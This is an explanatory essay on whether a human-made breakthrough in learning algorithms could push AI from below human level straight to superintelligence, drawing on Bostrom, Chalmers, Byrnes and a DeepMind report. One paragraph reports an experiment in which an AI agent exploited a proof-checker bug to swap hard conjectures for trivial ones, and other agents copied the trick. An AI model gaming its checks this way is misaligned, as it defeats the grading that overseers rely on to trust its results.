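# Could a human-made breakthrough carry AI past human level to superintelligence?

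## What is this path to superintelligence, and how does it differ from the others?

Superintelligence, or ASI, means an AI system far more capable than humans across virtually all domains. Nobody has built one. People who expect one usually picture either steady growth, in which companies train ever larger systems of the present kind, or a feedback loop, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation designs a better successor. General AI still lacks some human abilities, and many human researchers are looking for advances that would supply them. Even without steady growth or a feedback loop, one of those advances might be so powerful that the first system built on it is well above human level.

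In a simple version of this path, a laboratory's best system cannot hold down an ordinary office job because it never learns from its mistakes. A few of the laboratory's scientists then find a different way for machines to learn. Within weeks, a system trained by the new method outperforms the best specialists in every field it is tested in. The laboratory never has a machine of roughly human ability to study, sell or worry about.

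That story contains two claims. One is that AI makes an *overshoot*, going from below human level to well above it in one advance, with little or no time in between. The other is that the advance comes by a *human-led path*, on which human researchers do the decisive work and AI serves at most as a tool. Either claim can be true without the other. People might make the crucial discovery and get only a modest gain from it, or AI systems might make it and get an enormous one.

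### Where human level ends and superintelligence begins

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system roughly as capable as one person across most cognitive tasks. Google (2025) described it as AI at least as capable as humans at most such tasks, but did not specify which humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, specifies the median human. It adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, because current models are.

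The benchmark for superintelligence varies much more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in an essay that Edge published, wrote that a superintelligence would vastly outperform the best human brains in every significant domain. Genewein and colleagues set a far higher standard, under which a superintelligence beats large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. The experts have only the technology of 2010, so they can't win by first building a superintelligence themselves. The machine must reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time, though it may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

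The lower bar is the ability of an outstanding individual, and the higher bar is hundreds of thousands of person-years of expert labour. A breakthrough could carry a system past every living mathematician, lawyer and engineer and still leave it short of the higher bar. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at expert level in every field would arguably also count as a form of superintelligence, between their two definitions. The claim that a breakthrough could take AI to this middle level is much weaker than the claim that it could take AI to the higher bar, and arguments for the first do not automatically support the second.

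*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs by length. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, separates speed from continuity, which is whether abilities improve smoothly or in sudden jumps. Even a very fast takeoff could be smooth. Overshoot is mainly a claim about continuity, because if a single advance skips the human level altogether, there is hardly any takeoff period to measure.

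### What today's systems can do, and what they lack

Today's leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs), which developers train in stages. In pretraining, a very large neural network called a transformer learns to predict text across an enormous body of human writing. Each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of the network's internal numbers, called parameters. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. Genewein and colleagues report that, over the past year, these later stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the amount of computation they use. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the model can still improve its answers by using more computation at run time to write out long chains of reasoning, sample several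 attempts and pick among them, look things up, or use tools such as a code interpreter.

Genewein and colleagues list what the most expensive runs had achieved by late 2026. AI systems had proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. They had proposed a proof, formalised in the proof language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups. They had translated Bun, a 500,000-line codebase, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They had also found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel.

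AI's abilities are still uneven, however. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that general-purpose models could still fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. That finding came some months before the proofs, but Genewein and colleagues, who know about the proofs, still describe a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI.

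The missing ability cited most often is continual learning, which means continuing to acquire knowledge and skill after training ends. A model with frozen parameters can keep notes, but its network stays the same even after a month of work. Retraining it on new material tends to damage what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists continual learning among the problems that any plausible AGI would have to solve, along with generalising to unfamiliar situations, knowing what one does not know, and learning from limited data. On most tasks, current systems need several orders of magnitude more experience than a person does. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) groups the shortfalls into different but largely overlapping categories: persistent memory of a situation, goal-directed autonomy,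 self-monitoring, interaction with an environment, and learning and adaptation.

If these are many separate gaps, researchers will probably close them one at a time and the systems will improve piecemeal. Overshoot is easier to imagine if a single missing piece holds everything else back. Some people think one does, including Steven Byrnes, whose essay *Foom & Doom 1* rests on the idea of a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. If anything, recent work on continual learning suggests piecemeal progress. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a shift from the narrow problem of forgetting in a single model to the question of whether a whole system should keep a capability in its parameters, in an external memory, or in a library of skills. If that approach works, continual learning may arrive through a long series of engineering improvements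 rather than a single discovery.

### Four pathways, and where the breakthrough belongs

Genewein and colleagues distinguish four ways of getting from AGI to superintelligence.

The most familiar path is scaling, which means using more computation, bigger models and more data. It is also the only path with a track record to extrapolate from. Each year, computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Together these multiply *effective compute* by about 11 a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25), which the report rounds down to ten. Ten years at that rate would increase effective compute ten-billion-fold. It is much less certain how much more capable this would make AI, and suitable training text may run short later this decade.

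A second pathway is a collective of many AGI agents, none of them above human level, that together might solve problems no single agent could, much as a research institute outdoes any one of its members. Agents can exchange information far faster than people can, and an operator with enough hardware can add more at will. Nobody yet knows on which kinds of problems such groups would be much smarter than their members.

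Recursive self-improvement is the path in which AI systems do research that makes the next systems better at AI research. They might write better code and design better chips, produce training data for their successors, or specialise and use the resources this saves for further improvement. Progress could then speed up, but it could also stall, for instance if nobody can evaluate superhuman work fast enough to steer it.

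The remaining pathway is algorithmic paradigm shifts, meaning changes to a different kind of learning algorithm or architecture. The human-led breakthrough belongs here, though it fits imperfectly. Genewein and colleagues start their pathways from AGI, whereas in the overshoot scenario the decisive advance comes while AI is still below human level, and AI skips the AGI stage. Their category also covers new paradigms whether humans or AI find them, and they expect that even systems short of AGI may help with the search.

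The pathways are not mutually exclusive, and progress on one can speed up the others. A new algorithm would run in data centres that companies built for scaling, and the resulting system could then do AI research itself. If scaling hit a limit, more researchers would probably look for a new paradigm. AISafety.info, an introductory website, discusses new paradigms alongside growing inputs and self-improvement, and compares the leap a new paradigm might bring to the change in bombs after the Manhattan Project. But it gives most weight to AI's own contribution to AI progress.

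### An evolution or a paradigm shift?

Genewein and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advance by how far they depart from current practice. An *evolution* extends current methods, for example through longer working memory, continual learning, or training agents to make decisions in interactive environments. They think AGI will require some of these changes, and large groups are already working on all of them with the biggest models. A *paradigm shift* replaces current methods, for example with a completely new architecture or a new procedure for optimising the network. Their examples, which they acknowledge are speculative, include networks of spiking artificial neurons on brain-like chips, analog computing, and systems that learn by reinforcement from the start. They expect such shifts mainly after evolution of the present paradigm has reached its limit.

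The line between a new paradigm and an evolution of the current one is blurry. The report discusses Mamba and S4 as evolutions, though by most ordinary standards they are new architectures. Their computation grows in proportion to the length of the text they process, while a standard transformer's grows with the square of the length. The label also doesn't determine how large the resulting jump in ability would be. A new paradigm might reduce energy use and leave ability about where it was, while an evolution might take AI past human level if it removed the one weakness of a system that was superhuman in every other way.

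The report calls forecasting the effects of a true paradigm shift "near impossible". Scaling forecasts fit a curve to past results and extend it, and a paradigm that nobody has invented has no past results. Its data, energy and computation needs are unknown, so curves drawn for transformers may not apply to it. The merits of a new approach may also show only at large scale, and getting there takes heavy investment, on hardware and software tuned for the old approach. Genewein and colleagues conclude that researchers should take the pathway seriously even though they cannot forecast it, and should study the limits that apply to any learning system. That seems right, but it only justifies paying attention to the pathway, since ignorance about the next paradigm is no evidence that it will bring a huge jump.

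A paradigm shift may not be needed. The same report sets out a theoretical argument that a large enough predictor, trained on varied enough data and combined with explicit planning, approximates an ideal general agent. On this argument, the current paradigm might reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental barrier, though the report calls the argument neither complete nor conclusive. If the argument is sound, scaling would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway, and a breakthrough would get there sooner or with fewer resources.

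### Two ways to a fast takeoff

Bostrom's book offers a simple relation that shows how the breakthrough route differs from self-improvement:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to gain a further step of intelligence from a given amount of effort. In an invented example, superintelligence lies 100 units above human level, effort is 10 and recalcitrance is 5. The system gains 10/5 = 2 units a year, so it needs fifty years to reach superintelligence. To get there in one year, either effort must rise fiftyfold, to 500, or recalcitrance must fall to a fiftieth, 0.1.

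Self-improvement increases the top of the fraction, the effort put into improving the system. Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, a point Bostrom calls the crossover, that effort grows with the system's intelligence. If the two are proportional and recalcitrance stays constant, the system improves at a rate proportional to its intelligence, so its intelligence grows exponentially. A human-made breakthrough instead reduces recalcitrance, the bottom of the fraction. The same researchers, working the same hours, solve a problem that had absorbed their effort for years. Bostrom describes a project that lacks only one last insight. When that insight arrives, the system may leap from below human level to far above it. Self-improvement requires an AI system already good enough to do research, whereas a breakthrough requires only people who find the right idea, and progress may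 look slow until they do.

The relation cannot show how likely either event is, because it is true by definition and intelligence has no agreed unit for measuring the rate. Bostrom relies more on the top of the fraction. He expects effort to grow once AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and talent, and he thinks this alone could produce a fast or moderate takeoff. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* found the last-insight case conceivable but weak, since late insights of that size seem rare and one could tell the same story about any unfinished project. Another suggested that AI might be special because the right algorithm may be so unlike today's methods that it does not work at all until it suddenly does, but added that someone would then have to explain why intelligence should be like that.

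## Why might an advance that reaches human level go beyond it?

A breakthrough that fixed the weaknesses of today's AI might yield a machine only about as able as a good office worker. People who expect it to go further usually rely on one of three arguments. The first is that human level may be such a narrow range that a large advance would overshoot it. The second is that today's systems may be so far ahead of people in some respects that fixing their main weakness would put them ahead overall. The third is that a more efficient way of learning would have the use of data centres that companies built for a less efficient one. These arguments rest on different premises, so any of them can fail without the others.

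### A narrow target

Human intelligence is the product of one species' history, and there is no obvious reason why chips and learning algorithms should run into difficulty at human level. AISafety.info compares intelligence with size. All humans fall within a tiny part of the range of sizes found in the universe. If possible minds vary as widely, AI would probably pass through the human range quickly.

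Whether a breakthrough would carry AI past the whole human range depends on how large a step it is. Suppose, in a toy model with invented units, that the range from a weak human performer to an outstanding one is 1 unit wide and a breakthrough lifts AI by 3 units. Nobody knows how far below the range AI would start, so the starting point is treated as random. A step that crosses the lower edge of the range is then equally likely to end anywhere in the 3 units above that edge. Only the first of those units is in the human range, so the step clears the range 2 times in 3. More generally, a step of length *s* that enters a range of width *w* clears it with probability 1 − *w*/*s* if *s* is greater than *w*, and never clears it otherwise.

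Applying this to real AI requires measuring the human range in the same units as technical progress. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts the gain from a tenfold increase in effective compute at about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession. (About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) This guess is based partly on exams, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. If the human range runs from three standard deviations below average to three above, it spans 6 ÷ 1.2 = 5 tenfold increases. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* puts the same range at roughly two tenfold increases. Redwood Research also mentions an estimate based on the correlation between brain size and IQ, which suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations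 per tenfold increase and so a narrower range.

Suppose a breakthrough is worth a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or three tenfold increases. The toy model then gives these results:

| Basis of the estimate | Width of the human range, in tenfold increases | Chance that a thousandfold step clears it |
|---|---|---|
| AI exam and contest scores | 5 | none |
| Brain size and IQ, low figure | 3 | none |
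| Spread of IQs, converted to training compute | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| Brain size and IQ, high figure | 1 | 2 in 3 |

Depending on the estimate, overshoot is anywhere from impossible to probable, and the estimate that draws on actual AI systems makes it least likely. None of these widths is very reliable. Redwood Research describes its own error bars as huge, and records from chess, Go and other tasks are a better guide than any of these conversions.

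*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, an online essay, points out that small differences in the settings that govern how a brain grows and learns can produce large differences in intelligence. Near Einstein's level, a slightly better mind may solve particular research problems much faster. Doubling a system's training compute looks like a bigger change than the difference between two exceptional brains. But the essay acknowledges that it is not obvious that doubling the compute would take a system from the level of a great physics professor to Einstein's.

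The toy model also assumes that developers reach the human range by chance from a random distance, but they are aiming for it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of reasons to expect a jump, describes imaginary guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass a certain speed. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make such a gun, so buyers would get a far better weapon at a far higher price. If human-level AI is valuable in the same way, companies will try to reach it as early as they can, and the first system to get there may be barely good enough and extremely expensive. AI Impacts also doubts that human level is a single threshold, because people differ in skill and how a machine compares with them varies by task.

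If companies lack only money, the gun example is a good reason to expect an advance that reaches human level to go only modestly beyond it. But if they lack an idea, spending more does not reliably bring them closer to human level, and how far the advance takes AI depends on the idea.

### A missing ingredient

Current systems are already far beyond people in several ways. Genewein and colleagues note that an LLM can take in several books in seconds and has memorised large parts of the internet. An operator can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can stop and restart the copies. Identical copies can share learning directly, by averaging the adjustments that each one's experience would make to its parameters. If a system with these advantages still can't hold down a job because it lacks one ability, the first system to gain that ability will also have the other advantages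 from the start.

Whether an advance that reaches human level also goes beyond it depends heavily on how many insights are still missing. If none are, today's methods need only more scale and refinement. Successive models would do the work of a trainee, then of an experienced employee, then of the head of a research group, perhaps within months but without skipping a stage. If at least one insight is missing, models could improve for years at what they already do well and still be unable to carry out original research from start to finish. Once somebody finds the last missing insight, the first system that can do the whole job would also know more than any person and work much faster, so it could outperform everyone even if it were crude compared with later systems.

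The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the missing piece is continual learning. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours on LLM tools for podcast jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, and his main complaint was that they never got better with practice. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one longer written instructions.

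Patel argues that once AI can learn on the job, copies will spread through the economy and pool what they learn, which human employees cannot do. Ten thousand copies in different jobs would gather ten thousand years of working experience in one year, and each copy could then draw on all of it. He thinks such a system might quickly become a superintelligence in practice even if nobody improved its algorithm again. The system might be quite ordinary when its developers finish training it and extraordinary a year or two later. Because most of the gain would come after the breakthrough, while the copies are at work, this would be a short takeoff on a human-led path but not strictly an overshoot.

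Pooling experience may be harder than it sounds. Genewein and colleagues caution that an agent that learns from records of another agent's actions can miss information about cause and effect that it would have gained by acting itself. Patel has also become more cautious about a sudden gain. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compares continual learning with learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and developers are still improving. He expects early versions of continual learning soon, human-level versions perhaps five to ten years later, and rivals to copy each advance. Partial substitutes for continual learning already exist. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that several companies offer models that can take in one to two million tokens, or pieces of text, at once. Two million tokens is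 about 25 novels.

Researchers also disagree about what is missing. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who has started a company to build continually learning agents, puts LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. If Sutton is right, several ingredients are missing. The argument then applies only to the last one to be found, and its effect would depend on how much AI could already do without it.

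Whether an advance carries AI past human level also depends on how abilities combine. In another invented example, a person scores 1 for knowledge, 1 for speed and 1 for learning, while an AI system scores 10, 10 and 0.001. If overall ability is the product of the three, the system starts at a tenth of human level, and an advance that raises its learning to 1 takes it to 100 times human level. But if the weakest ability sets the limit, as the slowest station does on an assembly line, the same advance takes the system from 0.001 to 1, exactly human level. Real work mixes the two cases. Extra speed and knowledge probably help a lot in proving theorems, but much less in experiments that have to wait for cells to grow.

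The "uneven skills" argument, as AI Impacts calls it, is that by the time a machine matches people at every skill a job needs, it may far exceed them at some. For example, by the time a self-driving car is safe enough to sell, it may be far better than any human driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts thinks this argument has been answered. The same thing should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare even though such replacements are common. People can also use machines for particular skills before a machine can replace a whole person. Drivers already navigate by computer, so self-driving cars will bring no leap in navigation. Similarly, office workers already use LLMs, so a new system should be compared with a person using an LLM, who already has access to most of what the system knows.

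AI Impacts concedes that people can't borrow every strength a machine has. For example, a fast computer that can't drive safely doesn't improve a human driver's reflexes. People also seem unable to borrow a model's speed or its ability to be copied, because a person who has to check and correct the model's work limits how fast the two can work together, and nobody can make ten thousand copies of that person. The objection therefore works well against superhuman knowledge but rather badly against superhuman speed and numbers.

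AI Impacts also considers a related argument, "starting high", on which the first example of a new technology may already score high on some measure. The first aeroplane, for example, was forty feet wide, and people did not have to build smaller ones first. AI Impacts replies that the measures on which this happens are seldom important. If they were, people would usually have been making progress on them by other means, and the new technology would appear as a jump in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. Humans are also evidence that a limited general intelligence can exist without soon becoming a much greater one. The usual explanation is that people cannot add hardware to their brains, whereas AI developers can add a great deal to their systems.

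### Unused computing power

Suppose a company trains its best model for 90 days in a large data centre, and its researchers then find a method that reaches the same ability with a thousandth of the computation. The data centre can now reproduce the old model in a little over two hours, but the company is unlikely to stop training there. If it runs the new method for the full 90 days, the new system gets the equivalent of a thousand times the old computation without any new hardware.

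A thousandfold saving in computation equals three years of progress in one step if effective compute grows tenfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use. At threefold a year, the rate for better algorithms alone, it equals a little over six years. Both figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected estimates of how fast software reduces the computation needed for a given result, and they range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. A thousandfold saving equals more than seventy years of software progress at the slowest rate and just over one year at the fastest.

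AI models need computing power to run as well as to train. If the new method also made running them a thousand times more efficient, hardware that now runs a thousand copies would run a million. Genewein and colleagues think an operator could run about twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computing capacity from other work, whereas training that many extra human researchers takes years.

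A new paradigm could start with more computing power than earlier ones had. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that five years passed between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT, and he attributes most of the delay to scaling up. That scaling has now happened, so a laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could soon give it enough computation to train models the size of a human brain. But Alexander expects this hardware only to remove the delay, not to produce a leap. He thinks laboratories will neglect new paradigms for as long as LLMs keep improving, then try several when LLMs stall, and progress will resume from the same point at the same rate.

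AI Impacts objects that most products, especially software, are easy to copy once someone has designed the first one, yet this rarely causes a jump. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a week, but it replaces players that were nearly as good. Plentiful hardware can amplify a jump that a new method has already made, but it is hard to see how it could create one. This objection seems right, and it means that most of the jump in the example comes from the thousandfold saving. With a twofold saving, the same data centre would provide only the equivalent of a few months of ordinary progress.

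Even a thousandfold saving in compute may not carry an AI past the best humans. On Redwood Research's figures, three tenfold increases add 3.6 standard deviations of ability, which would raise a system from the median of a profession of two million people to about 300th place. The same figures also allow for 27 times as many copies, each working about twice as fast, so the group might be superhuman even if no single copy was.

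The hardware also has to suit the method, and chips tuned for transformers might work poorly for brain-like or analog designs. A method that learned mainly by acting in the physical world would soon be limited by a lack of experience, however much computation it had.

### Methods that can be extended

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a more general reason to think that AI would not stop at human level. He distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His "extension premise" is that if there is AI, AI+ will soon follow unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

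He supports the premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, then by definition people will be able to extend it to produce AI+. The premise therefore depends on whether the method that first produces AI is extendible. Biological reproduction isn't, because although it creates human-level intelligence every day, nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in detail, is also doubtful, since beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks extendible, because researchers can improve the algorithm or let it learn for longer.

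An advance might stop at human level if no greater intelligence is possible, if no easy path leads from minds like ours to better ones, or if people are clever enough to build their equals but nothing smarter. Chalmers finds none of these possibilities very plausible in advance, though he does not rule them out. Steven Byrnes goes further in *Foom and doom 1*, arguing that anyone who expects a smooth takeoff has to name a bottleneck that lets a new paradigm do impressive things on the way to AGI but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of further work.

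The extension premise is weaker than overshoot, however. By "soon after" Chalmers means within decades, so the premise could be true even if nobody improved on human-level machines for twenty years. AI+ is also a much lower bar than AI++, and Chalmers relies on recursive self-improvement to get from one to the other. The premise does make it unlikely that progress after a breakthrough would stop at human level. If running the method for longer on the same hardware were enough to extend it, the twenty years might shrink to a few weeks.

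### A ceiling in human-made data

The bottleneck that Byrnes asks for could be the material that AI learns from. A model trained to predict human writing learns to write what people write, and greater accuracy would make it a better imitator without making it wiser than the people it imitates. Pretraining is similar in this way to brain emulation, which Chalmers gives as an example of a method that may not extend beyond human level. This worry would remain even if the supply of text were unlimited, because humans would still have written all of it.

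Developers have ways around the limits of human-made data. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop in which a model uses extra computation to search for answers better than its first guess, and developers then train the next model on the best of them. AlphaZero taught itself board games on this principle. The loop needs a reliable way to tell better answers from worse ones, since models that train naively on their own output stagnate or degrade. Proof checkers do this in mathematics, where AI systems have already gone beyond what any human had written, including with the Navier–Stokes result. Human-made data therefore cannot limit AI to human level in every field.

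AI may have more trouble passing human level in fields where nobody can grade superhuman work quickly. Grading can fail even in mathematics, where software can check proofs. Genewein and colleagues recount an experiment in which a group of AI agents worked on hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some other agents protested and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

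A deeper version of the worry is the Abstraction Barrier, a hypothesis of Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report. Current models absorb and recombine concepts that people have already turned into words and symbols. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover fundamentally new concepts, because that takes an agent whose own experience connects the symbols to physical reality. In the report's thought experiment, a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but the text contains only what people knew before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. If so, rapid progress on today's tests may reflect mastery of what humans already understand, and progress could slow sharply once AI has caught up.

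The thought experiment compares one model with a civilisation, so it doesn't show that the barrier lies at the level of an individual person. No human who had read only pre-Newtonian books would have arrived at general relativity either. That took many scientists, a great many observations and more than two centuries after Newton's *Principia*. Lerchner's claim that discovery requires an experiencing agent is also philosophically contested. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that new concepts have to come from contact with the world and not only from text.

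Genewein and colleagues reply that even if the barrier kept each individual system at about human level, many systems working together could still exceed that level. They add that a different kind of training, in which systems form concepts from raw sensory data and test them by acting, might remove the barrier.

A human-made breakthrough might consist of that kind of training, in which case the Abstraction Barrier describes what the breakthrough must supply and doesn't rule one out. But relying on such training would make a sudden leap less likely. A system that learned from the world could propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but it would have to wait for chemical reactions, living organisms and laboratory equipment to test them. Its advantage would appear first in fields such as mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer, and more slowly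 in fields that require experiments.

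## Is there an undiscovered principle of intelligence?

Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed recent account of what an undiscovered principle of intelligence might be. He trained as a physicist, has worked on AGI safety since 2021, and is now at the research organisation Astera, according to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026). In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the human brain runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that is much more powerful than an LLM and that nobody yet understands. Once researchers have a version that does anything impressive, he expects them to reach superintelligence within about two years, and possibly within a week. He hopes they fail, because he thinks nobody knows how to make such a system safe.

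### The brain as an existence proof

People can found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year without another species assigning them tasks. In 2025, Byrnes judged that AI systems were nowhere near doing this without human help. He reasons that some algorithm can do it, since people can, but he thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm.

His evidence for a better kind is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers that differ in their cells and connections. Byrnes believes that the whole cortex, together with connected structures such as the thalamus and basal ganglia, runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections. If so, the areas that handle vision and language differ largely because they learned from different inputs. Neuroscientists have proposed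 dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. Byrnes points out that anyone could turn a complete and correct theory into a program that sees, talks and does science, whereas existing simulations are very limited.

He has a second argument for readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform. The instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people with that one brain design took up farming, science and rocketry, none of which they needed for life on the African savannah. A design that compact can't include a separate module for every skill, so it must include some general way of acquiring skills.

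This leads Byrnes to a more radical picture of AGI than most of his colleagues have. He thinks nobody will have to adapt AI to each new industry, whereas economists tend to expect people to do this and many AI researchers expect AI systems to do it. A person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves rapidly within hours, without any research project, and Byrnes expects the same of a single AGI design.

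### From unimpressive to superhuman

Byrnes offers his numbers as guesses. He thinks one consumer graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. By his estimate, training would take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so his figure is about 2 × 10²². In practice, he expects researchers to train a system to adult level in a couple of weeks on something like ten H100s, a type of data-centre chip. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten of them could perform about 1.2 × 10²² in two weeks, which roughly agrees with his first estimate.

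He calls a method "seemingly irrelevant" if hardly anyone sees it as a route to AGI, though it may have enthusiasts and a few niche uses. He estimates that getting from there to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, the equivalent of at most fifteen people working for two years. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs develop into superintelligence. He expects the transition to take between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run produces both the first impressive system and the first superintelligence.

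These estimates leave out most of the work. LLMs can already do a great deal, so a new method will attract little money or attention until it does something they can't. Byrnes thinks getting to that point is only slightly easier than getting all the way to superintelligence.

Byrnes's reason is that the brain does not learn by imitation in the way LLMs do. He argues that LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which gave them useful abilities early but makes it unclear how they could go far beyond existing human knowledge. A person who hears a remark she doesn't understand asks what it means instead of repeating it in similar situations. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes predicts that an LLM trained on data with no grammatical language would never produce any.

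A system that had to learn everything for itself would seem weak for a long time, because it could not borrow human-level knowledge from training text. But if it could reach human-level understanding without copying, it would have no obvious reason to stop there. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which also started from scratch. Its developers could also give it more neurons, speed and curiosity than any person has, and merge what its copies learned. If the developers got stuck, they could turn to about 100,000 detailed papers on the brain, which would be much easier to use once somebody understood the outline.

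Byrnes uses Bostrom's relation to argue that none of this requires recursive self-improvement. People who expect LLMs to take off quickly usually think recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving AI, is high and rising, but that effort will rise even faster as AI systems contribute. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low from the first impressive result to superintelligence, so a small human team would be enough. By the time a system was excellent at AI research, the same general competence would have made it excellent at everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten an already short period.

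### What the genome and the cortex can prove

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so carries two bits, so the genome holds at most 750 megabytes, and only a fraction of that concerns the brain. Byrnes is therefore right at least that genes can't specify the brain's roughly 150 trillion connections one by one, and that much of the detail has to come from growth and learning.

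But an algorithm can be short and still take a long time to get right. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet the field needed many years of research to work it out. Another participant points out that the genome has room for, say, 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. Researchers who had found a few of them might have an extremely expensive AGI, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker, and might need years to find the rest. Natural selection also favours changes that help at the time, so partial versions of the brain's algorithm were probably useful too.

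Another participant in the discussion replies with the example of the steam engine. Engineers developed it from cruder engines that worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Byrnes himself replies that partial versions will exist but won't impress anyone, because a brain-like system that lacks an essential part can't do anything that LLMs don't already do. He is assuming that the first impressive result requires nearly all the innovations, leaving few to find afterwards. That may be true, but neither the size of the genome nor the uniformity of the cortex is evidence for it.

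A small genome also fits a different theory. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* describes a "genomic bottleneck", through which animals inherit compressed instructions for circuits that already work. A squirrel needs far less data than an artificial network to find its way around, because evolution has already supplied much of what the network must learn. On this theory, AI needs a better starting point more than a better learning rule. The theory explains a squirrel's navigation better than it explains human rocketry, since natural selection can't have built in a skill that no ancestor used.

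However, people invented rocketry by building on earlier knowledge. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success over other apes more to group intelligence than to individual intelligence, through innovations such as language. If so, the brain's algorithm led to rockets only after people had passed on what they learned for thousands of years. A single brain-like AI would have only one person's share of that group intelligence, although it could read what everyone else had written down.

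The uniformity of the cortex is also open to dispute. In *Beyond scaling*, Wack (2026) proposes that intelligence is a property of the whole brain. He sorts vertebrate intelligence into rodent, primate, human and cetacean levels. In his theory, these levels differ in how the brain generates and passes on feedback signals, as well as in brain size. He reports that nine of ten mammal species follow the same rule for the density of ion channels in the cortex. Humans are the exception, with fewer channels, and he thinks this saves energy for long-distance connections.

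If Wack is right, someone who understood one patch of cortex would still have to learn how the human brain coordinates all its patches. One participant in the discussion suggests that rat brains may already contain every fundamental insight, so that a researcher could get from rat to human by changing a single number. Wack's theory would make that much less likely. But he doesn't report a decisive test of the theory, and a difference in architecture could be simple, such as having more long-distance connections.

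AI researchers may already have found most of what the cortex does. A critic of Byrnes in the same discussion quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The critic adds that several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, match it but don't substantially beat it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. On this view, deep learning is already the simple core of intelligence, and there is no great discovery left to make.

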